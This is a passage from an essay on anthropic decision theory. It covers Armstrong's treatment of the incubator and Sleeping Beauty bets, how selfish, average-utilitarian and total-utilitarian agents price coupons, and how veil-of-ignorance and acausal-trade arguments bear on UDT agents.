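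Dividing the responsibility would make literal sense if the organiser picked one decider's answer at random and ignored the rest. Alice's answer would then have a one-in-nine chance of counting after tails and would be certain to count after heads. She could use these chances as ordinary probabilities when calculating the expected donation, and even a CDT agent would say nay. Under the actual rule, however, any one of the nine deciders can reduce the donation to zero by disagreeing, so it is odd to say that each has only a ninth of the responsibility.

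The correction also gives the wrong answer when each decider keeps a full sum. Dividing by nine again gives 110 for yea and 140 for nay, so selfish people who followed that calculation would say nay. Before the toss, they would each expect $350, when they could have expected $455 by saying yea. Alice should divide by the number of deciders when they jointly produce a single donation, but not when each receives a separate payment and cares only about that.

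## A bet offered to copies: prices for altruistic and selfish agents

In Psy-Kosh's problem, the coin determined who got to answer, but all ten people existed however it landed. In a thought experiment from Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias* (2002), the coin also determines how many people exist. In an otherwise empty world, a machine called the incubator tosses a fair coin. It creates one person after heads, or two identical people in separate, identical rooms after tails. (Bostrom's original swaps heads and tails and gives the two people beards of different colours.) Everyone knows how the machine works, but nobody knows how the coin landed or whether anyone else exists.

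Suppose each person can now pay x dollars for a coupon that pays $1 if the coin landed tails, and values every extra dollar equally. The most they should pay depends on how they feel about the other person who may exist. For selfish buyers, it also depends on whom they count as themselves.

### Two rules, and why bets do not decide between them

The obvious way to find the price is to calculate the probability of tails, for which philosophers have two rules. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), a person reasons as if she had been picked at random from everyone who actually exists. Somebody would exist after either result, so her existence is no evidence about the coin, and the probability of tails stays at 1/2. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), she reasons as if she had been picked at random from everyone who might have existed. There are three such people, one after heads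 and two after tails, so the probability of tails is 2/3. The rules still disagree if she learns that she is in Room 1, which the machine fills after either result. The probability of tails then falls from 1/2 to 1/3 under SSA and from 2/3 to 1/2 under SIA.

The same dispute is better known from the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and researchers toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on both Monday and Tuesday, and a drug erases her memory of Monday in between. The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2000 that on waking she should give heads a probability of 1/3 (the "thirder" position), and David Lewis answered that it should be 1/2 (the "halfer" position). In *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, Zhang (2026) defends 1/2 and thinks that thirders confuse how much an event counts with how likely it is. If a game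 pays $1 on heads and $2 on tails, a third of the winnings come from heads in the long run, but heads is still as likely as tails. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) supports Elga's answer.

One way to try to settle the matter is with a Dutch book, a set of bets that a person accepts one by one although together they guarantee a loss. Zhang describes an example by Christopher Hitchcock. On Sunday, Beauty can take a bet that wins $15 on tails and loses $15 on heads. At every awakening, she can take another that wins $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails. A halfer considers all these bets fair, so she accepts them if each comes with a tiny bonus. She loses about $5 either way, because after heads she loses $15 and wins $10, and after tails she wins $15 and loses $10 twice.

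But she accepts the awakening bet only if she treats today's choice as separate from the other day's. A halfer who expects to choose the same way on both days refuses, because she would win $10 or lose $20 with equal probability. Briggs found a similar set of bets that guarantees a loss for thirders who link their choices in this way. In it, the Sunday bet wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails, and each awakening bet loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails. The linked thirder values the awakening bet at ⅓ × (−20) + ⅔ × 10 = 0, accepts it for the bonus, and also loses about $5 however the coin lands.

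To avoid these traps, a CDT agent therefore needs to be a thirder and an EDT agent a halfer. Zhang concludes that Beauty should follow EDT and be a halfer. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017) suggests that variants of the problem might instead help decide between CDT and EDT.

Armstrong instead proposes to do without probabilities about one's own place in the world, because a CDT agent who uses SIA and an EDT agent who uses SSA generally make the same choices. Nobody can therefore infer either the probability or the decision theory from those choices. His anthropic decision theory, which is UDT applied to such problems, uses only the coin's chances as an outsider would see them, the fact that identical copies choose alike, and the agents' utility functions.

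He later softened this in *Anthropic probabilities*, where he wrote that questions about these probabilities do have answers, but that each answer is to a different question. If the incubator runs many times, half of its tosses land tails, while two thirds of the people it creates live in a world where the coin landed tails. On his view, decision theory determines which question matters for the choice at hand.

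### What altruists pay

A total utilitarian wants the sum of everyone's wellbeing to be as high as possible. If everyone buys at price x, one person loses x after heads, and two people gain 1 − x each after tails:

½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 1.5x

This is positive as long as x is below 2/3. The total utilitarian therefore pays up to 2/3, as a thirder would, although the calculation gives tails a probability of 1/2. Tails counts for more because it produces two buyers. Someone devoted to an impersonal cause pays the same, because two people contribute their winnings to it after tails. So does a copy-altruistic person who adds up the gains of all her copies.

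An average utilitarian wants the average wellbeing to be as high as possible. After tails, two gains of 1 − x average out at 1 − x:

½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − x

The average utilitarian pays up to 50 cents, as a halfer would. At a price of 60 cents, she compares a loss of 60 cents with an average gain of 40 cents and declines. The total utilitarian compares the same loss with a combined gain of 80 cents and buys.

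Sleeping Beauty could sensibly average over her own two days if she takes her winnings in chocolate, eats it at once, and values only the pleasant memory. After tails, the drug erases her memory of Monday's chocolate, so she remembers only one of her two wins.

The price of 1/2 also depends on there being nobody else to include in the average. Suppose the world contains n other people whom the bet doesn't affect. Buying now changes the average by −x/(1 + n) after heads and by 2(1 − x)/(2 + n) after tails. The average utilitarian breaks even at

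x = 2(1 + n) / (4 + 3n)

An average utilitarian would pay up to 50 cents if there were no outsiders, about 57 cents with one outsider, and about 65 cents with ten. The price approaches two-thirds of a dollar as the number of outsiders grows, because in a large population two copies' gains move the average almost twice as far as one copy's. So on a planet of eight billion people, she would pay almost the same as a total utilitarian, unless she averaged over her copies alone.

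SSA has a similar problem. Its probabilities depend on the "reference class", the group from which people imagine they were picked, and enlarging that group moves the probabilities towards SIA's. Armstrong sees a close analogy between this and the average utilitarian's problem. I think the average utilitarian is in the better position, because she cares about the outsiders and so can explain why they make a difference.

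Valuing average utility can also make a person look pessimistic. Armstrong imagines two independent, equally likely events, X and Y, where X would ensure humanity's survival. Suppose each has a probability of 1/2, and that a trillion people will ever live if X happens and 100 billion if it doesn't. To an average utilitarian, a coupon that pays $1 on Y is then worth five and a half times as much as one that pays $1 on X, because a dollar raises the average more when there are fewer people. Her preference resembles that of someone who accepts the Doomsday argument from SSA that humanity will probably die out soon, but she thinks survival is just as likely as everyone else does.

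Values also do hidden work in a recent argument for 1/3. In Abramowitz's *Sleeping Kelly* (2025), Beauty stakes a fraction b of her wealth on tails, at even odds, each time she wakes. She wants her wealth to grow as fast as possible over many experiments. On Sunday she therefore maximises

½ log(1 − b) + ½ × 2 log(1 + b)

On waking, a thirder maximises ⅓ log(1 − b) + ⅔ log(1 + b), which is the same expression multiplied by 2/3. Both are highest when b is 1/3, so she has no reason to change her plan. Abramowitz also proves that no Dutch book works against a thirder who accepts only bets that make her wealth grow, but one works against a halfer who follows the same policy.

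The proof assumes that Beauty bets from the same purse on Monday and Tuesday, so Tuesday's stake includes Monday's winnings. If she had a separate purse for each day and cared about their average growth, she would maximise ½ log(1 − b) + ½ log(1 + b). That is highest when b is 0, so she wouldn't bet.

### Three principles

Armstrong derives these prices from three principles, which he ranks from most to least intuitive:

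- *Anthropic diachronic consistency*: an agent can commit itself to a future decision, unless its future self has different preferences or does not remember the commitment.
- *Irrelevant outside details*: if identical agents face the same choices, with the same consequences and probabilities, they decide alike, however they came to be in that position.
- *Irrelevant inside details*: if two problems have the same setup, allow the same linked decisions and give every agent the same utilities from each of them, agents who know this decide alike in both.

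Consistency is enough to determine the price for an altruistic Sleeping Beauty. On Sunday she works out the best price and commits her later selves to it. The commitment holds because they share her aims and remember Sunday. Her Monday self could not commit her Tuesday self in the same way, because her Tuesday self will not remember Monday.

Nobody exists before the incubator tosses its coin, so nobody can commit in advance. Armstrong therefore adds the principle about outside details. The people in the rooms are in the same position as copies of an earlier person who did commit, so they should pay what those copies would. He supports this by imagining a second drug that makes Beauty forget everything before Monday except her knowledge and preferences. If someone offered to sell her the lost memories back for just long enough to make her decision, it is hard to see why she should pay, since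 nothing in them would help her choose.

Selfish copies have conflicting preferences, so the consistency argument does not apply to them, and Armstrong must rely on the principle about inside details. A causal decision theorist can object that this principle tacitly assumes EDT, because it considers only outcomes in which the copies make the same choice. Armstrong answers that even a causal decision theorist would want other people, and her own future copies, to follow the principle, so selfish agents can regard it as a deal that benefits them all. His results for selfish agents are therefore the least secure, because an agent can want everyone else to keep a deal without having a selfish reason to keep it herself.

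He also extends the theory to agents who are not identical, through self-confirming links.

### A gnome in every room

Armstrong originally thought that selfish people should pay 1/2. A selfish buyer loses x if the coin landed heads, gains 1 − x if it landed tails, and does not care what anybody else wins or loses. An average utilitarian faces the same gains and losses, so by the principle about inside details both buyers should pay the same price.

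Beluga disagreed in *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*. Imagine that there are two cells, and that each has contained a gnome since before the toss. After tails a person appears in both cells, and after heads in only one. A gnome adopts the goals of whoever appears in its cell. None of the gnomes knows which cell the machine would leave empty, so each expects company for certain after tails and half the time after heads. When somebody does appear, that is ordinary evidence, and it raises the probability of tails to 2/3. Before the toss, a gnome that will serve a selfish person can expect

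¼ × 0 + ¼ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − ¾x

from advising a purchase. The zero stands for the case in which its cell stays empty and it has nobody to serve. The advice is good up to a price of 2/3, and Beluga saw no reason for the selfish person to ignore it.

Average utilitarians should still pay 1/2, because their gnomes can adopt the shared goal before the coin falls. A gnome in an empty cell then cares if the person next door loses money. A gnome waiting for a selfish master has no goal yet, and may never have one. According to Beluga, this difference is why selfish people are not equivalent to average utilitarians.

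A commenter called lackofcheese made the argument more precise by separating two kinds of gnome. One is indifferent to everything if its cell stays empty. The other adopts the goals that an occupant would have had. The distinction makes no difference for selfish people, who are themselves indifferent to worlds they are not in. For total utilitarians it does. A gnome that cares about the total only when it has company expects

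¼ × 0 + ¼ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 1.25x

and recommends paying up to 4/5. That is the right price for a person who cares about everyone's winnings, but only in worlds where she herself exists.

An ordinary total utilitarian can also reach 4/5, but only by mistake. If she raises the probability of tails to 2/3 because she exists, and then doubles the gain because there are two buyers, she counts the second buyer twice. She would then buy at 75 cents, although that policy loses an average of 12.5 cents when judged from before the toss. Deciders who say "yea" in Psy-Kosh's problem make the same mistake.

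*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) contains a simpler example. Each time she wakes, Beauty chooses Left, which pays 5 if the coin landed heads, or Right, which pays 2 if it landed tails. Left averages 2.5 per experiment and Right averages 2. But a thirder who also assumes she makes the same choice at every awakening will value Left at 5/3 and Right at 2/3 × 2 × 2 = 8/3, so she picks Right.

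Armstrong suspected that adding the gnomes changed the problem. If the coin also determined how many gnomes there were, so that none was ever left alone, a gnome would advise paying only $1/2. If a lonely gnome hated the person next door, its pleasure at that person's loss would cancel the other gnome's concern, and the gnomes would recommend any price below $1. Beluga replied that a gnome is a suitable adviser only if it wants what the person wants when the person exists, and wants nothing otherwise.

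Armstrong then tried gnomes that serve the nearest person. A gnome in an empty cell would adopt its neighbour's goals, and the advised price would again be 1/2. lackofcheese objected that a selfish person doesn't care about a world that she is not in, whereas this gnome does care about such a world. The remaining dispute was whether a selfish person has any stake in a world where an exact copy of her exists in her place.

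### Thirder-selfish and halfer-selfish

Armstrong came to think that both answers are right, but for people with different values. Call the two people who exist after tails Jack and Roger, and suppose that after heads the machine is equally likely to create either of them. If everyone buys at price x, the utilities are as follows.

| World | Chance | Total utilitarian | Average utilitarian | Jack, thirder-selfish | Jack, halfer-selfish |
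|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Jack exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Roger exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | **0** | **−x** |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 2 − 2x | 1 − x | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Highest price | | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The two selfish Jacks differ only in how they value the world where Roger exists and Jack does not. Thirder-selfish Jack is indifferent to that world, while halfer-selfish Jack counts Roger's loss there as his own, though he does not care about Roger in any world that also contains Jack. Both assign a definite utility to every outcome, so UDT can be applied to either.

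In ordinary life, a person continues through time and is never copied, so the two kinds of selfishness always lead to the same choices. Armstrong compares "selfish" to "featherless biped", a partial description that people mistake for a complete one. He concludes that it is pointless to argue over which Jack is truly selfish.

The zero in the table is a convention. It has no effect here because buying a coupon does not change who exists.

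You can't tell from the price alone whether a buyer cares about anyone else, since thirder-selfish Jack pays as much as a total utilitarian. But Jack's motive to buy is weaker. His expected utility at price x is ½ − ¾x, half the total utilitarian's, and Armstrong points out that this difference matters for people with mixed motives. Someone who adds halfer-selfish Jack's utility to a total utilitarian's gets 1.5 − 2.5x and pays up to 60 cents. Adding halfer-selfish Jack's utility to thirder-selfish Jack's instead gives 1 − 1.75x and a maximum price of about 57 cents.

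### Identity as a pattern of caring

Each kind of selfishness matches a view about what makes someone the same person over time. On the psychological view, a person continues as whoever inherits her memories, beliefs and preferences. An exact copy who exists in Jack's place has all of these, so it makes sense for halfer-selfish Jack to value him. Armstrong asks whether anyone would treat a friend differently after learning that he was a perfect copy and that the original had never existed. Halfer-selfish Jack would happily use a teleporter that scanned him, built a copy far away and destroyed the original.

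On the physical view, a person is a particular body or organism. Thirder-selfish Jack fits this view and might well refuse to use the teleporter, but we would have to specify his values in more detail to answer such questions. In the most extreme version, he cares about no future self at all.

Armstrong would start from whom an agent cares about and treat that as its identity. He thinks philosophers usually work in the wrong order, first deciding who a person is and then concluding whom she should care about if she is selfish. His approach removes a well-known puzzle. A student pays a library fine. As a middle-aged lawyer she remembers paying it, and as an old woman she remembers her career but has forgotten the fine. If memory makes someone the same person, the student is the lawyer and the lawyer is the old woman, but the student is not the old woman. Caring produces no such contradiction,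 because the student can care about all three stages of her life while the old woman cares only about herself and the lawyer.

He treats punishment the same way. Suppose someone has lost all memory of a crime she committed. A court that wants to deter crime can ask whether people thinking of breaking the law care what happens to someone in her position, instead of asking whether she is still the criminal. They presumably do care, so the threat of punishing her will influence them.

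Armstrong also has an evolutionary explanation for why identity seems simpler than this. Genes do better in an animal that looks after the body it will have tomorrow. In humans, a continuous body, memories of the past, influence over the future and strong concern for one's later self have therefore always occurred together, but copying or memory erasure would separate them.

Concern can also come in degrees. Suppose that when only Roger exists, Jack gives Roger's money a weight of c. Jack then breaks even at x = 2/(3 + c), which is 2/3 if c is 0, about 0.57 if c is 1/2, and 1/2 if c is 1.

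One commenter thought it might be worth arguing about how to extend "selfish" to unfamiliar cases. People who agree that sparrows, crows and pigeons are birds may argue about the first penguin they see, and there may still be a best answer. So Armstrong's conclusion does not follow just from the two Jacks' agreement in familiar cases. But anatomy and ancestry can settle whether a penguin is a bird, and it is hard to think of a fact that would settle whether Jack should mind Roger's loss.

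Beluga, playing devil's advocate, suggested that an egoist might pay in counterfactual mugging because the selves who see heads and tails both grew out of one earlier person, which makes them both him. People from the incubator have no past, so an egoist there would have no more connection to the person who might have occupied his cell than to the one next door, and he would pay no more than 1/2. lackofcheese replied that reflective consistency already explains why someone would pay the mugger, whether or not she is selfish. An egoist who doesn't know how the coin fell must also decide how to weigh the people he might turn out to be. If two of them exist after tails, he can add their winnings or average them, and a shared past does not determine which he should do.

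### Learning one's room

Wei Dai tested Armstrong's original price of 1/2 by asking what a selfish person should do on hearing that she is in Room 1. She can now buy a coupon that pays $1 on *heads*. Armstrong answered that the news changes her preferences along with her information. Suppose she considers beforehand whether to commit herself to buying if she hears "Room 1". After heads she will be the buyer. After tails there is only an even chance that she will be:

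½ × (1 − x) + ½ × ½ × (−x) = ½ − ¾x

She would therefore commit to any price up to 2/3. Once she knows she is in Room 1, she no longer cares about the person in Room 2, so a loss after tails counts in full. Buying is now worth ½ × (1 − x) + ½ × (−x) = ½ − x, so she will pay at most 1/2.

A dealer can exploit this. He sells her the coupon for 60 cents before she knows her room, with the sale void if she is in Room 2. When she learns that she is in Room 1, he buys it back for 55 cents. Somebody is always in Room 1, so somebody always loses 5 cents. Armstrong accepted that she might be exploitable in this way if she broke her commitments. Her preferences shift in the same way as those of Dai's egoist at the copying machine.

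Neither Jack has this problem under UDT, because his utility function does not change with what he learns. If the machine assigns the rooms at random, thirder-selfish Jack pays up to 1/2 for the heads coupon and halfer-selfish Jack pays up to 2/3, both before and after he hears his room number.

Dai's other test uses people who already exist. Someone takes 100 people off the street, tosses a coin, tells 99 of them how it landed and tells the remaining one the opposite. A selfish person who hears "heads" should surely pay up to 99 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads. But on Dai's reading of Armstrong's rule, a selfish person acts like someone who averages over everybody she might be, which here means everybody who heard "heads". If the ticket costs x dollars, those people gain 1 − x on average when the coin lands heads, and the only one of them when it lands tails loses x. The rule therefore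 sets the price at 50 cents, as if she had learned almost nothing. Dai added that in an infinite universe, where everything that can happen does happen to somebody, a person following the rule would never learn anything from evidence.

Armstrong replied that the average should include all 100 people. Then 99 of them gain 1 − x after heads and one loses x after tails, so the price is 99 cents. Dai pointed out that averaging over everyone would give a different answer in the incubator, where a person in Room 1 would pay 2/3 for the heads coupon instead of 1/2. Armstrong then suggested keeping the smaller group but accounting for how much more often people hear "heads" when it is true.

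His later account avoids the difficulty. All 100 people exist however the coin lands, so a selfish person of any kind cares only about herself. She hears "heads" 99 times in 100 if it is true and once in 100 if it is false, so she will pay up to 99 cents. Dai's test therefore refutes the rule of averaging over all the people one might be, but it does not count against being halfer-selfish.

### Learning one's name

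The remaining complaint, from lackofcheese, concerns a person who will pay only 1/2 for the original coupon. She knows that her name is either Jack or Roger. If she learns that it is Jack, she ignores the world in which only Roger exists. That leaves a chance of 1/4 for heads and 1/2 for tails, so she would pay 2/3. She would pay the same if she learned that it was Roger. Before she learns her name, she would refuse to buy the coupon for 55 cents, although she can be sure she will wish she had bought it once she learns her name.

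Unlike in counterfactual mugging, no other possible version of her gains from this, since Jack and Roger would both have preferred the higher price.

Armstrong replied that this person combines two incompatible sets of values. She averages over the people she might be, as a halfer does, but then drops the worlds where she doesn't exist, as a thirder does. Before she knows her name, she gives full weight to a world that contains only Jack or only Roger. Once she learns it, she gives full weight to the world she exists in and none to the other. If she had given such a world half weight from the start, she would have been thirder-selfish and paid 2/3 all along. If she is halfer-selfish, then after learning that she is Jack she still cares about the world in which only Roger exists, and still pays only 1/2.

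This answers the charge of inconsistency, which lackofcheese had made against that particular way of averaging, not against every halfer. It also makes halfer-selfishness look less like selfishness. Jack now knows his name, yet he turns down a good bet because of money that Roger would have lost in a world where Jack was never born. He can defend this only if he thinks of that Roger as himself.

### A trillion trillion philosophers

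The gap between 1/2 and 2/3 is small because tails creates only one extra person. If tails created N people instead of two, a total utilitarian would pay up to N/(N + 1), while an average utilitarian would still pay up to 1/2 if no one else existed.

Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher is an extreme case. Physicists are about to test whether the universe contains a trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion. A philosopher who uses SIA tells them not to bother, because the universe is almost certainly the larger one, and offers to bet on it at a trillion trillion to one. Armstrong supposes that there is one such philosopher in the small universe and a trillion trillion of them in the large one. If they are total utilitarians, the bet is reasonable, because only one philosopher loses if the universe is small, while a trillion trillion win if it is large. If they are selfish, Armstrong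 writes, they will bet only at even odds.

According to his own table, that is true only of halfer-selfish agents. A thirder-selfish philosopher ignores worlds where he doesn't exist, and any particular philosopher is a trillion trillion times more likely to exist in the large universe, so he would accept the same extreme odds as the total utilitarian. Beluga saw that the gnome argument leads to this result and did not think it a strong objection. But Armstrong made the bet look sensible by pointing to the enormous number of winners, and a thirder-selfish philosopher cares about only one of them.

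## Choosing before knowing who one will be: does ignorance justify altruism?

Jack, waking in one of the incubator's rooms, has to decide how much the people he might have been should count. Moral philosophers have used this kind of uncertainty to argue for impartiality. Suppose someone chooses how to arrange a society before she knows her place in it. She can't favour herself, so even if she is selfish she has to consider everybody. The economist John Harsanyi published one version of this argument in 1953, and the philosopher John Rawls made another central to *A Theory of Justice* in 1971. UDT agents also choose before they know where they will end up, and they keep to what they chose, so the argument might seem to make them altruists.

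### Two plans for two people

Suppose that two people will live under one of two plans. Plan X gives the first person 10 units of wellbeing and the second person none. Plan Y gives each of them 4. The chooser cares only about her own wellbeing and is equally likely to be either person:

X: ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5

Y: ½ × 4 + ½ × 4 = 4

Harsanyi's chooser takes X. A utilitarian does too, because X produces 10 units in total and Y produces 8. The two always agree when the number of people is fixed, since someone with an equal chance of being any of n people has an expected wellbeing equal to the total divided by n.

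Rawls imagined people choosing from behind a "veil of ignorance." They don't know their place in society or their talents, and they have no basis for assigning probabilities to the places they might occupy. He argued that they should therefore make the worst position as good as possible, a rule known as maximin. Under this rule they choose Y, because the worst-off person gets 4 in Y and nothing in X.

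Harsanyi's calculation already allows for ordinary caution, so caution of that kind doesn't explain the disagreement. If the 10 and the 4 were thousands of dollars, and wellbeing rose with the square root of income, X would be worth about 1.6 and Y would be worth 2, so his chooser would take Y as well. Maximin is far more cautious. Under maximin, 4 units each is better than a million for one person and 3.99 for the other. In a 1975 reply to Rawls, Harsanyi imagined a New Yorker with a tedious, badly paid job who is offered an excellent one in Chicago but would have to fly there. Under maximin, he should stay in New York because the plane might crash.

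A UDT agent has prior probabilities and maximises expected utility, so it follows Harsanyi rather than Rawls. Rawls also objected that people should not agree to terms they could not bear to keep once they knew their place in society. That objection does not apply to an agent that keeps to its policy whatever it observes.

### The loser's button

Suppose a UDT agent actually starts in this position, chooses X, and then learns that it is the second person. Its room has a button that would switch both people to Y. Pressing the button would bring it 4 units, so a selfish agent that updates would press it.

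The UDT agent still gives a weight of ½ to the world in which it came first. If whoever comes second reasons as it does, a policy of pressing the button always leaves the society with Y, which is worth 4 to the agent. Not pressing is worth ½ × 10 = 5. So even though the agent values only itself, it stays in its room with nothing, and somebody else gets 10 instead of 4.

Ignorance alone doesn't produce this restraint. Suppose the other person decides independently and would never press. A policy of pressing is then worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 7, because the agent's choice affects only the world in which it is second. Now let r be the probability that the two decisions are linked. By not pressing, the agent loses 4 units in the world where it is second and gains an average of 6r in the world where it is first, so it holds back only if r is above 2/3. Exact copies always meet this condition, but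 two strangers behind the same veil meet it only if they also decide in the same way.

An agent like this acts as if it cared about people in proportion to its prior chance of being them, so in other cases it would choose differently from a real altruist. If it had started with only a 30% chance of being the first person, it would have expected 3 from X and 4 from Y, and would have chosen Y. An impartial altruist would still have chosen X for its higher total. And if there were a third person whom the agent could never have been, it would not give up one unit to bring him a hundred.

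It is unclear why the loser should keep to the plan. Greene discusses the same difficulty for Rawls as the compliance problem. Once someone learns that she is well off, why should she obey rules that benefit the badly off? He thinks his own theory has an answer, because people who follow the decision rules they would have chosen from behind a veil are best suited to do well in life. That answer is good in Newcomb's problem, where the person who leaves $1,000 behind also collects the million, but poor for the loser under X, who gets nothing while someone else gets 10.

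Greene draws the relevant distinction elsewhere, when he asks why prudence is easier to defend than altruism. Following the philosopher David Brink, he answers that prudence compensates the person who makes the sacrifice. A child who resists one marshmallow now gets two later, but someone who gives up a marshmallow for a stranger may get nothing back. Whether the loser is compensated depends on whether she regards the winner she might have been as herself.

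### Real ignorance and imagined ignorance

The egoist about to enter the copying machine in *Where do selfish values come from?* really doesn't know which copy she will be. She exists, she has a preference about what her copies will do, and she can act on it before the machine starts. In a weaker, everyday example, two friends renting a flat with one large bedroom and one small one might fix the rents first and then toss a coin for the rooms. The loser has a reason to pay the agreed rent that doesn't depend on any theory of justice, because he agreed to it himself when it was in his interest.

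Rawls's veil of ignorance is a hypothetical position that people can adopt whenever they like by setting aside what they know about their own advantages. They need a reason to do this, and the usual one is that nobody deserves to be born talented or rich, so these facts should not affect the rules. Someone who accepts this moral reason is already partly impartial. An egoist who knows that she is the first person can reply that she was never uncertain about it, and UDT gives her no reason to pretend she was. Under UDT, she should follow the policy that was best by her own prior. If that prior made her certain of being first, X was always better for her, and she has no obligation to the second person.

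The argument also depends on how the chooser's utility function refers to the chooser. If it contains a fixed description of Ann, as in Dai's stable design, the agent chooses whichever plan favours Ann, even if it does not know whether it is Ann. A veil of ignorance changes the choice only for an agent that wants the best for "me", a preference that is hard to represent in UDT.

One could try to represent not knowing who one will be by listing two worlds, "I am first" and "I am second", with a probability of ½ each. But the same two people exist in both, with the same wellbeing, so an outsider would see only one world. A utility function that ranks worlds as an outsider describes them can't include a chance of being somebody. It can include a weight for each person, and weights of ½ give the same 5 and 4 as before. Equal chances and equal concern therefore lead to the same arithmetic, and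 someone who builds the agent with equal weights has built an impartial agent. The chances at least describe something that the egoist at the copying machine anticipates, but it is hard to say what they describe for an agent that nobody ever copied.

### How far back to start

If an agent should judge its policies from an earlier standpoint, that standpoint must be specified. Greene first considers the beginning of the agent's life, but finds this arbitrary because the agent would act on a prediction made just after its birth and ignore an equally accurate one made just before. He therefore prefers the beginning of everything.

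He supports judging the choice from the earliest possible standpoint with a case involving two psychologists, each right 90% of the time. The first gives the agent $1 billion after predicting that it will accept an offer of $1,000. Later, the second gives it $1 million after predicting that it will refuse. Judged from between the two predictions, refusing is better, because the billion is already settled and only the million is still open. Judged from before both, when both payments still depend on the agent's choice, accepting is worth about $900 million and refusing about $101 million.

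Imagining a choice made at the beginning of the universe doesn't make the agent any kinder, however, because Greene has it evaluate the plans with its present utility function. A miser who does this sets aside his knowledge of what happened but keeps his values, so he asks which policy would have made him richest.

Greene draws a similar contrast when discussing the philosopher Christopher Meacham's theory, in which agents follow the strategy they would have chosen with their initial beliefs. On one reading, these agents set aside all their evidence, which Greene compares to stepping behind a veil. But they choose plans for their own decisions, while Rawls's choosers select rules for a whole society.

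An early standpoint leads to general altruism only if the chooser also doesn't know what she will value. Rawls's choosers meet this condition because they don't know their own conception of a good life. But to calculate an expected utility, a chooser who might have either of two utility functions has to combine them. Multiplying one function by a positive number leaves its owner's preferences unchanged, yet it can reverse which option the combination favors. Suppose the chooser is equally likely to be either of two people, and that X gives them utilities of 10 and 0 while Y gives them 4 each. X is then worth 5 to her and Y is worth 4. If the second person's utilities are multiplied by 3, X is still worth 5, but Y is worth 8. Harsanyi believed that people can compare their wellbeing well enough to fix a common scale. That is plausible for two people with similar needs, but much less so for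 a person and an agent that wants paperclips.

### Insurance against never existing

Armstrong (2017), in *Acausal trade*, rejects the idea that every agent should serve a mixture of all the values it might have had, weighted by how likely each was before anyone existed. He imagines a predictor telling you that you had an even chance of being born as someone else, with values you find stupid. He sees no reason for you to serve those values, because you would gain nothing by it.

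To illustrate the proposed bargain, suppose the world is equally likely to contain an agent with values V or an agent with values V′. Whichever one exists has 10 units of resources, each of which adds 1 to its own utility if kept. It can instead spend 3 of them on the other's goals, raising the other's utility by 6. If both agents would keep everything, each set of values scores ½ × 10 = 5 on average. If both would share, each scores ½ × 7 + ½ × 6 = 6.5, so the deal would have been good for both before either existed. But as Armstrong puts it, "never-existence insurance always arrives too late": the agent that exists now scores 7 by sharing and 10 by keeping everything.

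Armstrong's argument concerns what could lead an agent to change its decision theory. An agent that expects Newcomb's problem or a counterfactual mugging gains by binding itself beforehand. One that first hears of the mugging after the coin has landed tails is too late to gain this way, but it is lucky to have learned the result before it bound itself to pay. Armstrong adds a variant in which the payment depends on whether 17 × 19 is 323. The agent may not know the answer for a moment, and could commit itself then, but he thinks it should do the multiplication instead. Most agents can bind themselves early enough to avoid facing such problems unprepared, but none can do so before it exists.

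This is consistent, but it commits Armstrong to refusing in Nesov's original version of the mugging, where the agent also hears of the game too late. Anyone who thinks the agent should pay there needs a different reason for refusing here. Sharing loses the agent 3 units in its own world and gains it 6k in the other, where k, as in the mugging, is the weight it still gives that other world. If the two agents' decisions are linked, the agent shares when k is above ½. A UDT agent whose prior treats the two worlds as equally likely has a k of 1, so it shares. Armstrong's agent has known since its first moment that it exists, so its k is 0 and it doesn't share. The disagreement is therefore about which prior an agent should begin with, and calculating expected utilities can't settle it because the calculation needs a prior.

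A person can consistently honour a commitment that her predecessor would have made on her behalf, yet feel no obligation to somebody she might have been who wanted something else. This seems to conflict with the principle about irrelevant outside details in Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, which has people created by the incubator act on a commitment that nobody actually made. But the principle covers only identical agents, and an agent with values V is not identical to one with values V′.

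Armstrong allows some exceptions, in which the agent has something to gain now. If the predictor simulated both agents before creating one, the simulations could have struck a bargain, and an agent that might be a simulation could gain by agreeing. If many agents had already accepted the deal and punished any that did not, an agent would benefit from joining them. If every possible world is real, an agent that cares what happens in the others can trade with their inhabitants. Armstrong also argues that even if ideal FDT agents ought somehow to accept the deal, people are not such agents and need not build any.

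An agent with fixed values did not exist before its builder chose those values, but the builder did, and could have given the agent a policy of sharing. A builder with values V would do so only if it expected V to benefit in return. An earlier chooser who had not yet acquired any values would have no motive to do so.

### One person at 10, or two at 6

Both plans in Harsanyi's case contain the same two people. Suppose instead that one plan creates a single person with a wellbeing of 10, and the other creates two people with a wellbeing of 6 each. The chooser might be either of two possible people. Under the first plan she has an even chance of never existing, and she has to give that outcome a value, z:

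one person: ½ × 10 + ½ × z = 5 + z/2

two people: ½ × 6 + ½ × 6 = 6

| Value of not existing | One person | Two people | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 6 | two people |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | neither |
| 4 | 7 | 6 | one person |
| She is certain to exist | 10 | 6 | one person |

With N possible people in the calculation, the plan with two people is better by (2 − z)/N, so the answer changes at z = 2 whatever N is. In effect, the chooser adds up each existing person's wellbeing minus z. When z is 0, she ranks plans as a total utilitarian does, and when she assumes that she will exist whatever happens, she ranks them as an average utilitarian does. The veil is therefore compatible with both positions, which led to different prices for the coupon.

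Selfishness doesn't settle the choice either. Thirder-selfish Jack assigns zero utility to worlds in which he doesn't exist. That convention made no difference when he was buying a coupon, but here it determines his choice.

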